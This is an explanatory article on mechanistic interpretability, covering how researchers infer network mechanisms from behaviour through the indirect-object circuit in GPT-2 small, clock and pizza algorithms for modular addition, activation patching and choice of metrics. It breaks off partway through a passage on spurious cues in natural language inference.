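# Inferring the internal mechanisms of neural networks from regularities in their behaviour

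## What is being inferred, and about which parts of a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts. People choose the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody writes down the steps the trained network follows to reach an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps by examining and altering the network's internal computations. Much of this work begins with the observation that a network treats a whole family of inputs in one regular way. Researchers then infer that some stable mechanism inside the network produces this regularity.

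One much-studied case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A language model, which predicts how a text continues, completes it with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the mechanism behind this behaviour in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". They generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model scored the right name above the repeated name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

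The number of exceptions to this regularity depends on the scoring. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49%, and most of the remainder must have gone to words other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on IOI. We would expect such a gap if the lower figure requires "Mary" to beat every other word and the higher one only requires it to beat "John".

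Some mechanism must produce any regularity in a network's output, because the network computes its output from its input. The stronger claim, and the one worth testing, is that a limited set of parts does the same job whenever a sentence of this kind comes in, and that a person can describe that job. This could easily be false. The network might handle different names by different routes, or spread the work across so many parts that no description is much shorter than the weights themselves. Regular outputs are not enough to distinguish these cases because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, two models can match in every input and output and still compute differently.

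### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture that also underlies ChatGPT and Claude. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. From then on, it keeps one running vector for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it and adds a result, which stays there unless a later layer removes it.

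GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron). If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream before layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a normalisation step,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Applied over and over, these equations make the final state a plain sum: the original token vectors plus everything that any layer has added.

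An attention layer in GPT-2 small contains 12 attention heads, which work in parallel and add their results separately. A head moves information from one position to another. At position $t$ it adds

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, h_s,$$

where the weights $A_{t,s}$ sum to one and fix how much the head takes from each earlier position $s$, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what it takes and in what form it delivers it. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable matters: where a head looks is one question, and what it copies from there is another. An MLP block, by contrast, works on each position by itself. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each of them and projects the result back.

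In the running example, the architecture alone shows that at least one attention head must take part in producing "Mary". The model makes its prediction at the last position, the word "to", but "Mary" appears many positions earlier, and MLP blocks cannot move information between positions.

At the last position, the model multiplies the final residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The usual measure of IOI behaviour is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference, so in a sentence with that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

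Because the final state is a sum, the logit difference splits into contributions from individual parts:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) \approx \sum_c \big\langle o_c,\; W_U[\text{Mary}] - W_U[\text{John}] \big\rangle,$$

where $o_c$ is what part $c$ added at the last position. The equality is only approximate, since the omitted normalisation step rescales the terms. The formula also covers direct contributions only. A head can matter a great deal by changing where a later head looks, and such an influence shows up in the later head's term.

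### Components, features, circuits and mechanisms

A component is any part of the network that a researcher treats as one unit, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a neuron. The network does not determine which units to use, so the researcher has to choose them, and this choice limits what an investigation can find. For example, a researcher who treats an MLP block as one component will not learn that two of its neurons do opposite things.

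The programme of explaining networks by such parts and their connections goes back to *Zoom In*, in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Their main example was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. In the weights connecting simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer to such a neuron, the positive values form a curve. To test their interpretation, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the trained one.

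One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which share no property that would explain the mixture. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. Because of them, researchers look beyond single neurons to directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. A feature in this sense is a direction or subspace of the network's internal state that a researcher takes to represent some property of the input, such as the fact that the name "John" has already occurred.

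Authors define "feature" differently. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, define a feature as just a subspace and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activity both to predict the presence of a concept and to make a causal difference to it. A report that a model "has a feature for repeated names" is therefore a causal claim under the second definition but a more modest one under the first.

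A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim to be responsible for one behaviour. In *Zoom In* the nodes of a circuit were neurons or directions. Wang and colleagues worked at a coarser grain, with attention heads as nodes, and proposed a circuit of 26 heads for IOI. Counted as pairs of a head and a token position, it makes up 1.1% of the model. They claim that it carries out the following algorithm:

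1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

This is a circuit for a whole task, and its proponents judge it by performance over a set of sentences. Barez and colleagues distinguish it from a newer kind of circuit, which traces how features interact while the model processes one input. A circuit of the newer kind may be accurate for that input but be little help in understanding how the model processes others.

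The mechanism is the set of internal parts and causal interactions that produce the regularity, and a circuit is supposed to describe it. A circuit can be a good description and still be incomplete. The IOI circuit, for example, contains no MLP blocks. When Wang and colleagues disabled these blocks one at a time, the model still did well at the task, except when they disabled the first. When they disabled all the blocks after the first at once, the model could no longer do the task. So the MLP blocks belong to the mechanism in some way, even though the circuit leaves them out.

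### Four things that "stable" can mean

When researchers call a mechanism stable, they may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A mechanism can be stable in the sense that it recurs across the inputs of a task. For example, the same attention heads might do the same thing in a sentence about Mary and John at the store as in one about two other people at a school. Most published results are averages over many sentences, and an average can hide a minority of inputs that the network handles with a different mechanism.

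It may also hold when the prompt format changes. All of Wang and colleagues' sentences come from 15 templates with the same structure, an opening clause with two names and a main clause in which one of the two people gives something away. It is a separate question whether the same heads are responsible when the story runs over three sentences or the names appear in a list. Joshi and colleagues point to earlier work in which disabling a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit proved brittle when the inputs changed.

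Whether repeated searches return the same circuit reflects the search method at least as much as the network. The weights are the same each time, so any disagreement comes from the search. Joshi and colleagues warn that several circuits may produce the same effect equally well, and that the one a method returns can depend on its starting point and on optimisation choices. Agreement is not conclusive either, since a strongly biased method will return the same wrong circuit every time.

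Finally, the mechanism may recur across models, or across training runs of one architecture. *Zoom In* calls this universality and makes it the third of its claims. The paper reports curve detectors in four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), but describes its evidence as anecdotal and says that the recurrence of a few low-level features might turn out to be the exception. An account of a single network can do without this sense more easily than the other three. Olah and colleagues thought that the study of circuits could continue if universality failed, though it would be restricted to a handful of models important enough to justify the labour.

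### Three levels of causal claim

Findings about mechanisms also differ in strength. Joshi and colleagues classify them using a hierarchy from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, in which evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next level up. The lowest level is association, which means that two things vary together. The next is intervention, which means that changing one thing changes another. The highest is the counterfactual, which concerns whether the outcome in a particular case would have been different if one thing had been different.

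By recording a network without altering it, a researcher can observe associations. An internal value $h$ carries information about the output $y$ if $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. Wang and colleagues recorded three late heads in GPT-2 small, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero). On 500 samples, the more such a head attended to a name, the more its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. One can therefore predict fairly well what a head will add from where it attends. The correlation does not show that the model answers "Mary" because of these heads, since an earlier signal that "John" is repeated could be driving both the heads and, by another route, the answer.

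Association alone can be misleading evidence of what a head does. In the same model, two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the names, but their output makes the model less likely to predict the name they attend to. Someone who looked only at attention would have wrongly concluded that these heads help produce the right answer.

To reach the level of intervention, the researcher has to set a value $h$ to $\tilde h$, run the model again, and compare $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$, where $do$ marks a value set from outside. Wang and colleagues used a form of activation patching, replacing what each head sends to the output with the value from a sentence containing three unrelated names. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the average logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large rise.

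Joshi and colleagues themselves use head 9.6 as an example. They would accept the claim that intervening on this head changes IOI behaviour under the tested conditions, but not the claim that "head 9.6 is the IOI mechanism". The second claim implies that the head is necessary and that nothing else could do the same job. GPT-2 small is a counterexample, because it has backup heads that do not normally move the name to the output but begin to do so when the usual heads are disabled. The result also does not by itself extend to IOI sentences unlike those in the templates.

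The counterfactual level concerns a single run. An example is whether a model that completed the Mary-and-John sentence with "Mary" would have completed it with "John" if head 9.6 had produced something else. Joshi and colleagues write the counterfactual output for a particular input $x_0$ as $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0)$. They follow Pearl's procedure for finding it, which is to infer the background conditions from the observed run, change the one value, and then work out the result with those conditions unchanged. They argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step.

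A transformer's weights are fixed, every internal value can be inspected, and the same sentence yields the same logits each time, so a researcher can rerun a sentence with one head altered and read off the answer. This shows what happens in the edited run, but "had head 9.6 been different" leaves open what else would have been different too. The model may still answer "Mary" if the backup heads are free to respond, and may not if the researcher freezes them at their original values. Both are proper counterfactuals, and nothing in the network determines which of them the word "because" refers to in an explanation of the answer. Once the researcher has specified what stays fixed, the result supports a claim about this head on this sentence, but not about other sentences, and not a general claim such as "layer 9 encodes the indirect object".

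Loose wording on this point seems to be common. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". This was a pilot study, and its results depended on how the annotators read ordinary verbs, which some authors may use out of habit without meaning to make a causal claim.

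## What behaviour alone can settle

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct two networks that give the same outputs in one experiment but compute them differently. Each network is small enough to check by hand, with four units that are either on or off and all update at once. One network is recurrent, meaning that its units feed back into one another. Each unit reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on, but the units are noisy and get this right with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The other network is a feed-forward chain. Its first unit is on or off with equal probability, and each later unit copies the one before it, correctly about 70% of the time.

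The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads an output two updates later, from unit 1 in the recurrent network and from unit 3 in the chain. To see why the results match, write "off" as $+1$ and "on" as $-1$. Testing for an odd number then amounts to multiplication, and one update of the recurrent network is

$$S_i(t+1) = Z_i(t+1)\prod_{j\neq i} S_j(t),$$

where $Z_i$ is $+1$ when unit $i$ computes correctly and $-1$ when it errs. Applying the rule twice gives

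$$S_1(t+2) = Z_1(t+2)\,Z_2(t+1)\,Z_3(t+1)\,Z_4(t+1)\; S_1(t)^3\, S_2(t)^2\, S_3(t)^2\, S_4(t)^2 .$$

The squares all equal one, so units 2, 3 and 4 drop out and the output is the input multiplied by noise, as it is in the chain. He and colleagues chose the chain's copying rate so that in both networks the output equals the input with probability 0.5776, whatever state the other units start in.

No number of such trials can distinguish the two networks. But the experimenter can distinguish them quickly by also recording unit 2 after the first update, because this unit depends on three others in the recurrent network and only on unit 1 in the chain. Even if the sensor misreads a tenth of the time, about 17 trials with this recording give odds of 20 to 1 for one network over the other.

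The match holds only at this delay. After a single update, unit 1 of the recurrent network does not depend on the input, whereas unit 2 of the chain is a noisy copy of the input, so someone who read the outputs one step earlier could tell the networks apart. But He and colleagues prove that for any recurrent network of this kind and any delay, some feed-forward network has the same input-output law at that delay. A new behavioural test can therefore rule out one rival network, but another will pass it.

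### Two ways to add on a circle

He and colleagues built their pair on purpose. The best-studied case in which training may have produced something similar is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 10 + 3 = 1 because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add with a modulus of $p = 59$. The task has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 questions, so one can test a network on all of them and know its behaviour completely.

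Nanda and colleagues had already proposed an algorithm for transformers of this type, which Zhong and colleagues call the "clock":

1. The network places each number on a circle. The number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$, the frequency, fixes how far apart consecutive numbers lie.
2. It adds the two angles, using the identities $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and $\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$. This requires multiplying a value from one input by a value from the other, and the attention layer supplies the multiplication.
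3. It gives each candidate answer $c$ the logit $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the right remainder.

With a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its nearest neighbours on the circle. When $p$ is 59, it scores 1 and they score 0.994. The networks therefore use several frequencies and add up the logits. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

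One of Zhong and colleagues' networks, Model A, could not work like this. Its attention is constant, which means that it takes the same amount from both inputs whatever they are, and so cannot multiply them. It learned to add anyway, and it also placed the numbers on circles. According to Zhong and colleagues, it then takes the midpoint of the two points:

$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big),$$

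where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the disc divides into slices, and the network has to determine which slice the midpoint is in. The MLP block does this by doubling the angle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 sit at 300° and 90°. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, which doubles to 30°, or one o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the "pizza" algorithm. They established the doubling step by tabulating what the MLP block puts out for every input, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that this leaves open how the block does it.

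The two algorithms assign different logits:

$$\text{clock: } \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad \text{pizza: } \big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

As $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint approaches the centre, where the slices meet, and the extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums differ (8 and 10). Unlike a clock network, a pizza network should therefore show lower confidence in its answer when the inputs are nearly opposite.

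Zhong and colleagues measured how much the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference $a-b$ in Model A and in Model B, a standard transformer. They divided the logit's average spread among pairs with the same difference by its spread over all pairs. A low ratio means the difference largely determines the logit. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. They then edited the embeddings to leave only one circle. Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular differences, while Model B's accuracy did not vary with the difference. With three circles left, Model A's accuracy was 91.4% and Model B's was 100%. For each of Model A's main circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%.

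A list of right answers is consistent with both algorithms, but the logits, which are also outputs, favour one over the other. How much behaviour can settle therefore depends partly on how finely one records it. The scores of all the candidate answers provide more evidence than the model's chosen answer alone.

### Are the clock and the pizza one algorithm?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are less different than this suggests. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. According to the paper, the networks do something similar but looser. A neuron with a given frequency is active for a group of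 answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other groups, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of them.

This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it adds up the cosine logits of $m$ randomly chosen frequencies for a modulus $n$, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, whenever

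$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n = 59$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five frequencies are enough. Nanda and colleagues had found between three and eight in their transformers. McCracken and colleagues also trained clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs with moduli of very different sizes. In all three, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as expected from the theorem.

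Clocks and pizzas do differ in detail. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that run the same search procedure, one using a linked list and the other a queue. One can accept this comparison and still think that Zhong and colleagues found two mechanisms.

A second paper by several of the same researchers, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim that the clock as described does not arise in practice. The researchers grouped the neurons in the MLP block by frequency and recorded the inputs each group receives for every pair $(a,b)$. The pairs would form a ring, with all pairs of the same sum at the same point, if attention had already added the angles, but would fill a disc if the network had only added the two embeddings. The networks tested included two from Zhong and colleagues' public repository,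 one classed as a pizza and the other as a clock. Both showed the disc, and in each case two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance. A network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together gave a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that here took four dimensions to capture, so the method can detect shapes other than a disc.

This is good evidence against the clock as an account of what reaches the MLP block, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain. For example, they compared how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two inputs. The responses were almost perfectly aligned in Model A (99%) but much less so in Model B (33%), and a shared disc does not by itself explain why. The gap in the logits is easier to reconcile. A ratio of 0.85 still allows the difference $a-b$ to account for up to 28% of the variance in Model B's correct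 logits, so Model B may have some of the pizza's dependence on distance. The two kinds of network seem to share more of their mechanism than the 2023 paper claimed, though whether they count as using one algorithm or two depends on how much detail an algorithm is taken to include.

The dispute also shows that complete knowledge of a network's behaviour can leave its mechanism unsettled. Everyone involved could list the network's answers to all 3,481 questions and read every weight, but they still needed new measurements inside the network to show that the "clock" contained a disc.

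### One picture from two networks

Models A and B differ in architecture, but networks with the same architecture and the same behaviour can also differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents an example using networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running a network on every pixel produces an image, which is a complete record of the network's behaviour on that grid.

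One of the networks draws a skull and comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and the site produced a new generation by mutating the networks behind them, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Nobody set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network as an ordinary layered one that performs the same computation. For comparison, they trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The two skulls look the same. Because the layouts are identical, SGD could in principle have produced the Picbreeder network's weights.

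The SGD network ended up with very different internals from the Picbreeder network. Drawing each neuron's activity over all the pixels as an image shows the difference. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the SGD network, symmetry appears only in the output layer. The earlier layers contain irregular patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull.

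The difference between the two networks appears in their outputs when their weights are changed. When Kumar and colleagues varied a single weight of the Picbreeder network, the skull changed in an orderly way. One weight controls how far the mouth opens, for example, and another makes an eye wink. When they did the same to the SGD network, the skull was distorted in meaningless ways and nearly always lost its symmetry. The original outputs show only what a network does with its present weights. Changing the weights also gives evidence about its internal structure, because whether the picture stays symmetrical depends on whether both halves come from the same internal parts.

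Kumar and colleagues describe the SGD network as having a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because one regularity, the symmetry, is split between separate parts of the network, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, perhaps in large language models too.

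The SGD network's order might be spread over combinations of neurons, where looking at one neuron at a time would miss it. Kumar and colleagues checked this in two ways. They redrew each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activity varies most, and found only slightly more organisation. They also varied weights along random combined directions, and again the Picbreeder skull changed sensibly while the SGD skull fell apart. These results make hidden order less likely, though the researchers concede that they did not try every possible transformation. They chose the weight changes shown in the paper to present each network at its best, but they published the full set and report the same pattern for a butterfly and an apple.

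The skull example is strong evidence that networks with identical behaviour can have very different internals, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. It involves three small networks, each trained to draw one picture, and the judgement that one is orderly and the other is not relies largely on looking at the images.

### What behaviour can rule out

A proposed mechanism usually implies something about a network's outputs. If the outputs are different, the proposal is wrong or at least incomplete. Outputs that match don't rule out other mechanisms that imply the same result, so behavioural evidence is much better at eliminating mechanisms than at establishing them.

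Kumar and colleagues told GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers and asked how many things they had. It answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. This rules out the hypothesis that GPT-3's answer comes from a single adding procedure that receives only the three numbers and ignores what they count. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the model uses different algorithms for stationery and for animals, but the results don't establish this. The model might have one adding procedure and misread one of the quantities when the objects are animals, or some other part might shift the answer towards 10 after the addition. Two prompts with three trials each are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

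GPT-4 answers both questions correctly, but it could do so with a single adding procedure or with several separate ones that all happen to work. Kumar and colleagues make this point with the SGD skull, a flawless output produced by fractured internal mechanisms, although elsewhere in the paper they suggest that GPT-4 seems to have unified its procedures.

A well-chosen comparison can rule out more explanations than a single failure can. In 2025 Kumar and colleagues asked ChatGPT's image generator for an ape holding up a hand with an extra thumb, and it got the hand wrong every time. When they asked for a man with an extra thumb, it succeeded every time. The failure alone could have meant that the generator cannot draw extra thumbs, but the success with the man rules that out. It leaves open why the ability does not carry over to apes.

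Transfer to a new task works similarly. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models that reason well in familiar settings struggle when the setting changes, as with arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. A model that used a general method of column addition, with the base as a parameter, should have managed both. The failure counts against that hypothesis, but it is little evidence of how the model adds in base 10, where it might still use a regular procedure with the number ten built in.

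A further test of this kind would be to retrain the two skull networks on a modified skull. The Picbreeder network should learn it more easily than the SGD network, because training changes weights in small steps and the Picbreeder network still draws recognisable skulls when its weights change slightly. Kumar and colleagues expect this result, but they infer it from the effects of changing the weights and do not report retraining the two networks on a new picture.

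In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability researchers make too little use of behavioural evidence. They accept that a model's success at a task does not reveal how it does the task, but they object that many researchers therefore treat behavioural work as a separate and lesser activity. Philosophers who study explanation in biology and neuroscience describe the search for a mechanism as starting with a careful description of the phenomenon and returning to behaviour throughout to test and constrain hypotheses. Williams and colleagues recommend studies that, unlike benchmark scoring, map unexpected behaviour in edge cases, look for patterns of breakdown and test for the behavioural "signatures" of particular algorithms.

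Modular addition mostly supports them. The pizza algorithm is weak on nearly opposite inputs, which is such a signature, and the pattern in Model A's logits was one of two signs that led Zhong and colleagues to conclude that the model was not running the clock algorithm. But researchers can only look for the signature of an algorithm that someone has thought of. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, nobody had previously described the torus they found in one of their networks, so nobody could have tested for it earlier.

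Some rival explanations for how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John are easy to state and to test without looking inside the network. One is that the model repeats the first name it has read. If it still answers "Mary" when the sentence begins "When John and Mary went to the store", that explanation is wrong.

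## Choosing inputs that isolate one regularity

A model could complete the original sentence with "Mary" by following any of several simple rules. It could output the first name, the name that occurs only once, the name of the person who is not giving anything, or whichever name is not the last one it read. These rules would need different mechanisms, and the original sentence cannot show which one the model follows. A researcher can turn the loose observation that GPT-2 small "knows who gets the drink" into a testable regularity only by writing prompts on which the rules give different answers.

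| Prompt | First name | Name that occurs once | Name that is not the giver | Name that is not the last one read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | John | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was tired. John gave a drink to | John | no answer | Mary | Mary |
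| Mary went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to | Mary | John | Mary | Mary |
| At the store John, who had come with Mary, gave a drink to | John | no answer | Mary | John |

The first-name rule is easy to exclude. Wang and colleagues used their templates with the names in both orders. If the two orders were equally common, a model that repeated the first name would have been correct about half the time, but GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of the sentences.

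The other three rules agree on every sentence in that sample. Adding "Mary was tired" separates the single-occurrence rule from the rest, because both names now occur twice but John is still the giver. When Wang and colleagues added sentences of this kind, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored John above Mary in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had almost no effect (0.4%), so the added length was not the cause. The change should not have affected a model that only avoided the giver, while a model that only looked for a name occurring once would have had no basis for choosing and might have picked John about half the time. GPT-2 small's result fell between these two predictions, so neither rule describes the model fully.

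Harder versions of this test use prompts for which the rules predict different answers. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) includes a prompt with two extra sentences, so that Mary occurs three times and John twice. A model that suppresses the most frequent name should answer "John". The fourth prompt in the table has a similar effect with fewer words because it names the giver only once.

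The last column shows a gap in the original sample. In all 15 templates the giver is also the last person named before the blank, so a model could complete every sentence correctly without identifying the giver. Reordering the opening clause doesn't fix this; that requires a sentence with a different structure, such as the one about John "who had come with Mary".

### What a pair of prompts can isolate

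Researchers can compare rules like these using outputs alone. To find the internal parts responsible, they often use activation patching, which copies an internal value from the run on one prompt (the source) into the run on another (the base). Copying a value that is the same in both runs changes nothing, so the experiment can only detect parts that respond to a difference between the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This pair can reveal the parts that process which leader is named, but not the parts that determine that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

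The base input in the running example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The table represents each possible source by its three names, in order. The last column gives the average logit difference after Wang and colleagues copied the outputs of four heads in layers 7 and 8 from each kind of source. Without copying, the average was 3.55.

| Source | Giver's name | Place of giver's first mention | Does a name repeat? | Logit difference after copying |
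|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | changes | changes | yes, as in the base | −3.16 |
| John, Mary, John | same | changes | yes, as in the base | −0.99 |
| John, Mary, Mary | changes | same | yes, as in the base | 1.77 |
| Anna, Tom, Tom | changes to a new name | same | yes, as in the base | 2.45 |
| Anna, Tom, Paul | changes to a new name | no earlier mention | no | not in this test |

The first kind of source shows only that these heads can reverse the model's preference, not what information they carry. The next two sources separate the giver's name from its place in the sentence. Changing the place alone made the model favour the wrong name, while changing the name alone only weakened its preference for the right one. These heads therefore seem to send later heads mainly the position where the repeated name first occurred, and secondarily the name itself.

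Only the three-name source changes whether any name repeats. Wang and colleagues therefore used three-name sentences when they disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would still have carried the information that some name occurs twice, because every such sentence repeats a name.

The choice of source therefore partly defines the task. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that replacing a name with a random one changes the IOI task from producing the right name to choosing it over a random name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts when searching for the relevant parts. To confirm a hypothesis, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the hypothesis covers.

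### Choosing a task and a way to score it

Looking for the mechanism behind an ability is pointless if the model lacks that ability. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 small got 92% of their IOI prompts right, but only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour and none of their addition problems. A single-token answer also helps, because it can be measured with one score. Wang and colleagues used only one-token words for their 100 names and 20 places and objects, which also kept the words of different sentences aligned. A further reason for choosing IOI, given in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, is that the model gets some prompts wrong, so its successes can be compared with its failures.

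Accuracy can mislead when the right name has to beat every other word, not just the rival name. Mueller and colleagues scored models this way, and Llama-3.1 8B, which has nearly 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, got only 69% on IOI. Llama is unlikely to be worse than GPT-2 small at working out who receives the drink. It probably often predicted another sensible word, such as "his" or "the".

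The logit difference avoids this problem. If some part of the model adds the same amount $c$ to the logits of both names, the difference does not change:

$$(\ell_{\text{Mary}} + c) - (\ell_{\text{John}} + c) = \ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}}.$$

The measure is thus unaffected by anything that only makes the model more likely to output a name. For example, in the sentences with an extra mention of John, the average probability of the right name was 59%, compared with 49% in ordinary IOI sentences, but the logit difference only rose from 3.55 to 3.64. Most of the gain in probability must have come from words other than the two names. Someone who measured only probability could easily have concluded that the model had become much better at telling Mary from John.

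But the logit difference can be large when neither name is a likely continuation, and a change in it does not reveal whether Mary's score rose or John's fell. Probability answers the question of whether the model would actually output "Mary", but it is insensitive near its limits. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in the language model Llama 2, gives the example of a token going from 99% to 99.9999%. This is a change of less than one percentage point, but if all other logits stay the same, the token's own logit has to rise by

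$$\ln\frac{0.999999}{0.000001} - \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 9.22.$$

When an answer's probability is already near zero, a part that pushes the answer further down may likewise change its logit a lot but its probability very little. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how language models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both measures for this reason.

Accuracy is the least sensitive measure, because it changes only when the preferred answer flips. Suppose an intervention on the running example cuts the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5. The odds in favour of "Mary" fall from about 33 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, but "Mary" is still the more likely answer, so accuracy between the two names does not change. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) therefore argues for measuring the fraction of the logit difference that an intervention removes, which here is 86%. Accuracy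 is still useful for studying what causes outright errors.

### How a spurious cue enters the sample

A spurious cue is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the sample but does not make it right. The position of the giver's name in the IOI templates is an example. If GPT-2 small relied on that position, a researcher could correctly locate the responsible attention heads, confirm by intervention that they matter, and still wrongly describe them as identifying the giver.

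The standard demonstration that models learn such cues comes from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, were using three shortcuts:

- **Lexical overlap.** Accept any conclusion whose words all occur in the first sentence. This wrongly takes "The doctors visited the lawyer" to imply "The lawyer visited the doctors".
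- **Subsequence.** Accept any unbroken run of words from the first sentence, so that "The senator near the lawyer danced" implies "The lawyer danced".
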